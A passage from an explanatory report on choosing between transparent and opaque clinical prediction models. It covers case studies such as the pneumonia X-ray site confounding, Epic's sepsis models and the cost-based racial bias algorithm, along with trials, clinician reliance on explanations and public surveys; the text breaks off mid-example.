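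Testing the edited model by subgroup can expose some of the harm. Overall accuracy barely reflects it, because an edit may affect only a few patients. The change for people over 100 affected 28 of 5,000, a disproportionate number of them women. A hospital should compare calibration and missed cases before and after each edit, both in the patients whose predictions changed and by sex, age and ethnic group. It should use records that were not used for training or editing. In very small groups, it can check only for large errors.

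The hospital should also keep the unedited model, which may still be better for forecasting deaths. Staff can run both models on new patients and review the cases where they would lead to different decisions.

Finally, every edit needs a log entry. GAM Changer saves each edit with a timestamp and a comment, lets users restore earlier versions, and requires them to confirm all edits before saving the model. Wang and colleagues warn that these features cannot stop a user from adding a harmful bias. Besides the reason for the edit, a useful entry would give the number of patients affected and the evidence that would justify reversing the edit.

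## Testing a model that cannot be read

Nobody can redraw a curve in a neural network or a large tree ensemble, so a hospital that wants to use one has to judge it by its results. Some doctors and philosophers think hospitals should judge every model this way, readable or not. Tests have exposed serious faults in models that no outsider had read, but a model can also pass them and still lead a hospital to send the wrong patients home.

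### The case for relying on tests

Doctors already use treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes misled them. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene to protect people from lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because the people taking it were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates.

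Doctors' judgement is also hard to inspect. A doctor who thinks a patient looks septic can give reasons afterwards, but nobody can check whether those reasons produced the judgement. On this view, a hospital that picks the less accurate model because staff can read it accepts avoidable harm to patients, and it should be able to say what benefit justifies that harm.

EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues (2021) argue in *OASIS +* that predictive models should meet the same standard as drugs. If a trial shows that patients do better when doctors can see a model's output, hospitals should adopt the model even if no one can read it. They compare such a model to beta blockers, which prolong life in some patients with heart failure for reasons that remain poorly understood. Their study did not include a trial, so their own model has not met this standard. It replaces the points in the OASIS severity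 score with 200 boosted trees that use the same ten predictors. This raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.83 on 9,566 MIMIC-III patients, who came from the same hospital as the training data.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a model needs testing in more places than a drug does, and more often. A beta blocker acts on the same receptors in every hospital, so doctors can learn a good deal from a trial in another country. But a model's accuracy depends partly on how local staff treat patients and keep records, and its developer may replace it within a few years.

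The weakness of post-hoc explanations is another argument for testing. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, discusses heat maps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a network. A heat map shows where the network found something but not what it found. Doctors tend to assume a sensible medical reason, and so trust the prediction more than they should. The paper recommends relying on thorough validation instead. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which heat maps located disease on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did. Ghassemi still considers explanations useful for auditing models and catching their flaws, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of one of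 her talks.

This objection doesn't apply to a points score or a GAM. Rudin distrusts post-hoc explanations just as much, and concludes that hospitals should use models that don't need them.

Refusing every opaque model would also rule out systems that have no transparent equivalent. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. No real patient's care depended on the answers, and diagnosis is a different task from predicting death. But a points score cannot question a patient, so a hospital that rejects such systems gives up that ability.

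Hospitals also cannot expect to be able to read these systems soon. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) explains that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely because this has proved difficult. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text are more promising, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

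### X-ray networks that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that find pneumonia on chest X-rays still work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

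A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was 0.815 on the Indiana images, 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, and 0.733 on NIH patients alone.

The difference in prevalence explains how the combined figure could be higher than both. In the full collection from the two hospitals, about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

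Another network correctly identified which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The clues included the markers that staff place on images to show left and right. To check whether networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers built training sets that differed only in the relative prevalence of pneumonia at the two hospitals. When prevalence was equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When prevalence differed roughly tenfold, its AUC rose at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

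The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the AUC, estimated at 0.815, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The comparison within each hospital is more convincing, and it is easy to repeat. Anyone who tests a model on pooled records should also calculate its AUC separately for each site.

A model's performance can also drop within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of X-rays from one institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

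### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and prompt antibiotics save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, but it was proprietary, so outside researchers tested it much as they would test an opaque model.

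In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the model's highest score for each stay, then repeated the analysis using only scores from before certain events. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

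| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so part of its apparent performance came from data showing that doctors had already begun treatment. A reader who saw antibiotics in a list of coefficients could have suspected this immediately.

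Such clues explain only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. This suggests that about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from having to predict earlier with less data, and about 0.06 from its reliance on orders. The cut-off also probably lowers any model's AUC because a septic patient's highest score is taken from fewer scores.

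The choice of outcome may have contributed to the problem. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, notes that Epic based its definition of sepsis on treatment and care, whereas an earlier Michigan evaluation used diagnostic criteria. A model that learns to predict treatment will follow what doctors do. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found poor timing. Across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, the median warning came 0 minutes before sepsis began.

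In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which is opaque because it uses boosted trees. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old model's from 0.65 to 0.84. Counting only scores from before the first sign that sepsis was suspected lowered the new model's AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the old model flagged 6 to 13 patients without sepsis for each patient with it, and the new model flagged 3 to 7.

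The opaque model still uses medications and procedures as predictors, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), but it passed the test that the logistic regression had failed in Michigan. This result doesn't show that the model had to be opaque, because Epic had changed the outcome definition and let each hospital tune the model to its own records, and Wong and colleagues did not test an additive model with the same advantages.

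Two features of the study limit what it can show about missed sepsis. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If staff missed a case that the model caught, the study recorded a false alarm, even though early warnings are meant to help such patients. The researchers also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the new model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available.

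The AUC also depends on how researchers count predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the new model in 31,951 hospital stays near Boston while it scored patients without showing staff the results. They first gave each stay one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one.

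They then checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of the latest scores. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alerts that septic patients set off earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so they have less time to set off a false alert. Wong and colleagues found better hourly performance, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but their hospitals had tuned the model locally. A hospital that wants to know how often alerts will interrupt its nurses needs the figures for individual predictions.

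### An algorithm that used cost for need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that chose patients for such a programme. They compared its scores with later health and spending for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

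The algorithm did not use race as a predictor. Yet among patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs, which its developer treated as a measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more trouble getting care and trusted it less. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. If the hospital had selected patients so that the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill, the Black share of those chosen automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

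Ordinary validation would have missed this problem. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the predictions were well calibrated for both groups. Reading the model might not have revealed it either, because past spending and diagnoses are sensible predictors of future spending. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with an outcome the algorithm had not been trained to predict.

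They then trained new models on the same kind of data. The top 3% of patients selected by the model that predicted costs was 14.1% Black, compared with 26.7% for the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The patients selected by predicted conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by predicted costs, but this difference matters only if the programme aims to find expensive patients.

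The developer later confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Working with the researchers, it reduced the bias by 86% on one measure by changing only the outcome, so that the model combined predicted cost with predicted health.

### What external validation can miss

External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. It can show that a network's predictions depend on which hospital a patient came from, but it may not show that they depend on an effect of treatment common to both sets of hospitals.

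In the invented pneumonia example, 95% of asthma patients receive intensive treatment, and 6% of all asthma patients die. Suppose a team trains an opaque model on those records and tests it on 10,000 patients at other hospitals, 1,000 of whom have asthma. If these hospitals treat asthma the same way, the model predicts 60 deaths among the asthma patients and 60 occur. The model passes the test, although 250 would die if the hospitals relied on its predictions to send these patients home. Testing it at another hundred hospitals that treat asthma the same way would make the result look more reliable without revealing this danger.

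Testing the model at a hospital that treats asthma patients less intensively could reveal the problem. If the hospital gave intensive treatment to only half of its asthma patients, 150 of them would die instead of the predicted 60. Across all 10,000 patients, the model would predict 1,050 deaths and 1,140 would occur, a 9% excess that a team might blame on sicker patients. The error becomes obvious only when someone compares predicted and actual deaths among asthma patients separately.

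A computer can make that comparison for every recorded finding without anyone reading the model. It can also switch each finding on and off, as Habbous and colleagues did for AIDS. Doing this for the 46 pneumonia findings would probably have revealed the asthma effect in the old neural network, if it was there. Faults that involve a combination of findings are harder to detect in an opaque model, because there are far more pairs and groups of three to check. In either case, a clinician has to decide whether the effect is an artefact.

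Other test designs remove some of these problems, at a price.

| Design | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring before treatment | Credit for repeating doctors' suspicions | The effect of later treatment on the outcome | Reliable times for every order, and less data per patient |
| Silent running | The effect of the model's alerts on care | The effect of usual care on the outcome | Months in which patients get no benefit |
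| Testing where treatment differs | The assumption that care is the same everywhere | Differences in patients and recording | Finding such hospitals and sharing records |
| Randomized trial | Reliance on past outcomes to judge what using the model would do | Doubt about other hospitals and later versions | Many patients, and harm to some of them if the model is bad |

Scoring before treatment would not have caught the asthma error, because the treatment that lowered the deaths came after the prediction. Running the model silently would not have caught it either, since doctors would have kept admitting asthma patients. Both designs are better suited to an alarm like Epic's, where the main worry is whether staff learn anything new from it.

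Even running a model silently can be hard. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently at the same time, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care, so they had to study the new model while staff were responding to it. An alert can prompt staff to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can help the case count as sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched to the new model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

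### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can show that a model helps patients despite a poor AUC. After the Michigan results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that other organizations had reported benefits for patients. *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (2022) reports a trial in Cleveland that gives this claim some support. Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to care with alerts from Epic's original model, which went to doctors and a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them, and patients in the alert group spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment if it also reaches the pharmacist who prepares the drug.

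In a larger trial, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) tested an early warning system that deliberately uses such suspicions. It is based on patterns in nurses' charting, which change when a nurse is worried. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or not, and compared 60,893 admissions. The risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower in the units with the system, while unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common. If the system works by alerting doctors to what nurses already suspect, a test that excluded signs of suspicion would have removed the information that makes it useful.

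Trials have also reported fewer deaths with alerts from an opaque model and from a very simple transparent one. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 15,965 patients in Taiwan to care with or without alerts from a neural network that reads heart tracings. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the others had died, although the confidence interval narrowly excluded no effect. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), Arabi and colleagues tested alerts based on qSOFA, a score with three yes-or-no items, in 60,055 patients in Saudi Arabia. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. In the *OASIS +* comparison, qSOFA had an AUC of only 0.59 for predicting death in intensive care, the lowest of nine scores.

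None of these four trials compared a transparent model with an opaque one, so they support particular alert systems rather than either type of model. The effect of an alert also depends on what staff do when they receive it. A hospital could reasonably prefer a model with good trial results to one with a higher AUC but no trial.

Few hospitals could run such a trial. Reliably detecting a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6% takes about 12,000 patients in each group, and the difference in deaths between two good models is likely to be much smaller. The result also may not apply to the model's next version. For example, Epic released its boosted-tree version in the same year that Tarabichi and colleagues' trial of the logistic regression version appeared in print.

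A trial can also miss harm to a small group if researchers look only at the average. Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients receive usual care, and another 1,000 are treated at home or in hospital according to the invented model's predictions. Each group includes 100 people with asthma, and in the second group they are the only patients sent home. With usual care, 6 asthma patients and 99 others die, or 105 in total. With the model, 25 asthma patients and 99 others die, or 124 in total. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in total deaths in nearly one trial in five.

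Researchers can detect the harm by also running the model silently in the usual-care group and marking the patients it would have sent home. Among such patients, deaths rise from 6 in 100 with usual care to 25 in 100 with the model, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The researchers don't need to know that these patients have asthma, so the method works for an opaque model. But it detects the error only after about 19 additional deaths, whereas a doctor reading the coefficients of a logistic regression could have found it before the trial enrolled anyone.

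## How clinicians use transparent and opaque predictions

A clinician who reviews a model before a hospital adopts it can spend several minutes on each curve, but the doctor or nurse who later receives a score may have only a few seconds to consider it. Transparency could therefore help the reviewer find faults without helping the user make better decisions. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help users, but few used a transparent clinical model.

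### Trust, agreement and better decisions

Researchers may measure how much clinicians say they trust a model, how far they go along with it, or how often their decisions are right. Only the last of these directly affects patients, and the other two are poor substitutes for it. For numerical estimates, a common measure of agreement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

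If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees a prediction of 30% and settles on 20%, the doctor has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. The weight is the same whether the prediction was right or wrong, so a display that raises the weight may make decisions worse. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP chart or no explanation. Greater acceptance does not establish whether patients would have received better care.

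Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Only five measured attitudes, agreement and performance together. Thirteen tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five of these found that they did, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. Explanations increased trust and similar attitudes in four studies, decreased them in three and had no effect in three. Some of the decreases were desirable because the advice being explained was wrong.

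The review contains little evidence about transparent models. Twenty-six of the studies used deep neural networks, 12 used simulated advice and two used traditional machine learning. Most of the studies involved images or video, and only two took place in real clinics.

### Seeing the coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested transparency more directly, although their participants were laypeople estimating apartment prices. Across four experiments, 3,800 people used a linear regression to help them. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model had either two predictors or eight. Both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

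In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-predictor model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-predictor model, but they did not follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who had a model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

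The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients no longer did worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the model, and among those who read it, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference.

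The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could read the bathroom coefficient and see where the model would fail. Transparency helped them find the fault in advance, but it did not help the people using the model notice it. Doctors may be better than laypeople at spotting an implausible prediction in their own field, but they also have more to distract them.

### Wrong advice with an explanation

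Clinicians have missed faults in a model that were visible in its explanations. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they came with a heat map of the X-ray.

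The researchers also used models that they had deliberately biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heat maps did not prevent the loss, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A points score that listed "aged 80 or over" would have shown the fault more plainly, but clinicians might have accepted that too, because pneumonia is common in old age. The experiment did not test such a score.

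*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Without help, the clinicians' choices scored an average of 0.357. The clinicians then saw simulated recommendations, two-thirds of them correct, with different explanations.

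| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement about diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules that apply to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored significantly lower than they did without advice only when wrong advice came with the four features, the explanation most like a list of a model's largest terms. The differences between explanations could be due to chance. Clinicians' confidence hardly changed, at 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, so they had little sense that they were doing worse.

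On average, correct advice raised scores by 0.027, not a significant gain, and wrong advice lowered them by 0.058. With two correct recommendations for every wrong one, the effects cancelled out and the overall score was 0.356. If clinicians reacted the same way to a more accurate system, it would have to be right more than about 68% of the time to help. The clinicians could not learn how reliable the advice was, because the researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model.

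A good prediction can help clinicians even if its explanation adds nothing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with a model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also had a heat map explaining the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

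Explanations may still be useful in other ways. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a system that combined interactive risk charts with written recommendations reduced the mental workload of the 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians who tried it. A lower workload may matter on a busy ward, but it is a different benefit from making correct decisions.

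### Over-reliance and unwarranted rejection

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and unwarranted rejection means overruling it when it is right. Suppose a doctor and a model each judge whether 100 patients will deteriorate, and they disagree about 20. The model is right about 12 of these and the doctor about the other 8. The doctor would get four more patients right by always following the model than by ignoring it, and 12 more by recognizing which judgement was right each time. Making the model more persuasive can therefore add at most four correct judgements, and the other eight depend on the doctor recognizing the model's mistakes.

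Explanations do not reliably help clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Three studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, while two found that they made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. Clinicians with little confidence in their first decision were more likely to switch to the model's. Experts tended to trust the advice less, and in two studies they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

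Clinicians also rely more on models under time pressure. One study in the review found that a time limit made unaided diagnoses worse, but clinicians with a model relied on it and did as well as colleagues without a limit. This reliance helps only when the model is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, associates over-reliance with time pressure and with explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

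A good model may not help patients if clinicians reject its recommendations. Jackson and colleagues cite a trial on preventing blood clots in hospitalized children and a study of emergency triage, in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement and patients' outcomes did not change. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the advice as more useful but scored lower in the experiment, so a hospital that surveyed them about usefulness would have misjudged how they were using the system.

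Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that both problems arise partly because systems give clinicians a finished conclusion, which competes with their own reasoning. They would prefer software that helps doctors follow how a patient's condition is changing.

### What a clinician can check in the time available

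A doctor at the bedside can check whether a model's inputs are correct and up to date, and may know something that the inputs leave out, but cannot tell whether a coefficient is right or the model is well calibrated.

A doctor can easily correct a points score when a recorded value is misleading. In the 15-predictor score by Zhu and colleagues, a GCS of 3 to 6 adds 10 points, and a total of 60 points corresponds to a risk of death of about 31%. Suppose a patient with 60 points has a recorded GCS of 3 only because of sedation, and was fully alert beforehand. The doctor can subtract the 10 points, which leaves 50 and a risk of about 13%. This estimate is still rough, because the training records probably included other sedated patients with a recorded GCS of 3. Software could offer the same correction for an opaque model by letting the doctor change the GCS and run the prediction again.

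Clinicians may not look for such errors unless a score surprises them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, one clinician said they would open an explanation if the prediction conflicted with their own impression, but probably not if the two matched. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means nobody checks when the clinician and the model make the same mistake, such as overlooking a patient who is getting worse.

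### What patients and the public choose

Members of the public have given opposite answers about whether accuracy or explanation matters more. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in England. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing when automated decisions need an explanation. They then voted on three systems in four situations. The first system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

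| Situation | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and avoiding failed transplants. One group compared getting a kidney to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors wanted explanations in the two non-medical cases so that people could improve their prospects and challenge biased decisions.

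The juries considered a larger accuracy gap than hospitals usually face. The organizers set the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, whereas a well-built additive model often comes within 0.01 AUC of an opaque one. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke charity worker, while in the other cases they were people who would use the systems. The jurors also considered explanations for the person affected, which is a separate issue from whether hospital staff should be able to inspect the model.

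*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) appears to have found the reverse. In the study, 1,027 Danish adults chose repeatedly between hypothetical hospital systems that differed in six ways. This method, a conjoint survey, estimates how much each feature influences choices. Having a physician responsible for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the total influence, explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and performance for 6.6%.

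These percentages depend on the options the survey offered. Explanations ranged from none to as good as a physician's, a difference worth 1.94 on the survey's preference scale. Performance ranged only from as good as a physician's to significantly better, a difference worth 0.59. If the scale works like log-odds, as it usually does in such surveys, a typical respondent would have about an 80% chance of choosing a system that matches a physician in both explanation and performance over an unexplained one that performs significantly better. The survey included no system that performed worse than a physician, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including one would probably have given performance more weight.

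In a later survey, reported in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, dermatology patients gave more weight to explanation (26.6%) than to diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% against 16.0%).

The wording of the question also matters. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. When asked how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", people rated explanation as more important for decisions with high stakes or scarce resources. But when an explanation meant less accuracy, they put accuracy first for those same decisions.

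If a hospital asks patients whether they want explanations, they will probably say yes, but they may say no if asked whether they would accept more errors to get them. The hospital could ask a fairer question by describing the difference it has measured between the models, for example that one correctly predicts two more deaths per 1,000 patients with the same number of false alarms, while staff can check every step of the other.

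### What to show beside a score

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that clinicians often do not know, or are not told, the accuracy and risks of AI tools. At a minimum, a display should show the predicted outcome, the period the prediction covers, and whether it assumes the patient receives usual care.

The main inputs should appear with their times and normal ranges. Staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study in cardiovascular care, liked SHAP charts, but some did not understand the axis until someone explained it, and some wanted normal ranges. Recent trends are also worth showing because, as Sokol and colleagues point out, a patient who is recovering and one who is deteriorating can have identical values at one moment and so receive the same prediction.

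Describing the few largest contributions to a prediction in plain words will probably serve most users better than showing a full set of curves. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested medical students and the public and found that the format of an explanation often mattered more than its content, and that people preferred text. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them.

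Warnings should be visible without a click, because a clinician who agrees with the score may never open the explanation. They should appear only for patients they apply to, or staff will learn to ignore them. These examples are invented:

| Situation | Message |
|---|---|
| The GCS of 3 dates from a period of sedation | "Patient was sedated when scored. Risk may be too high." |
| A pneumonia patient has asthma | "This risk assumes hospital treatment. Do not use it to justify sending the patient home." |
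| The latest creatinine result is old | "Creatinine is 26 hours old." |
| The training records contain few similar patients | "Unusual combination of age and blood pressure. Use your own judgement first." |

An opaque model can show all of these messages, but its developers have to find the faults by testing. Any simplified account of such a model should be labelled as an approximation. *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays* (Wongvibulsin, Wu and Zeger, 2020) summarizes a random forest that predicts sudden cardiac death as a single decision tree, which sorts patients into eight groups. The tree accounted for 88% of the variation in the forest's predictions, so the two will give different risks for some patients. The display should show the forest's figure.

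Their tree also shows why even a transparent model needs review. Its first branch splits patients by hospital admission for heart failure, which the study recorded in 19 of the 75 patients who had the outcome and in none of the other 307. It is odd that none of those 307 people with serious heart disease had a recorded admission, and someone should check how the researchers recorded admissions before clinicians rely on the branch.

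The evidence is less clear on whether clinicians should commit to an estimate before they see the score. The apartment experiments suggest that they should, but Jackson and colleagues cite a clinical study in which people did better when they saw the model's advice first. The same review reports that showing a model's certainty improved diagnoses in one study, except when the model was highly certain. It also reports that people agreed with the model more when its output was phrased as an instruction than as a neutral description. More agreement is risky if the model may be wrong, so a description such as "risk of death 31%" is safer than an instruction such as "admit to intensive care".

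A hospital can test its own display by planting errors in practice cases. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers did a version of this by shuffling the reasons given for insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors. A hospital could also plant wrong predictions, and compare the decisions clinicians make when they see the display, only the score, or no model output. If clinicians accept most of the planted errors, the hospital should change the display, even if they say they trust it.

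## Choosing between the two models

After a hospital has measured the accuracy gap, repaired the transparent model and tested both models, the opaque one may still score higher on past records. The hospital then has to weigh that lead against the patients the opaque model would miss because treatment made similar patients in those records look low-risk. Missing even a few such patients can outweigh a large lead in accuracy.

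### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital wants a model that picks out the pneumonia patients who would die if sent home. It tests two models on 10,000 past patients, 1,000 of whom died, and assumes that those 1,000 would also have died at home. Each model flags 3,000 patients for admission. The transparent model flags 800 of the patients who died, and the opaque model flags 840.

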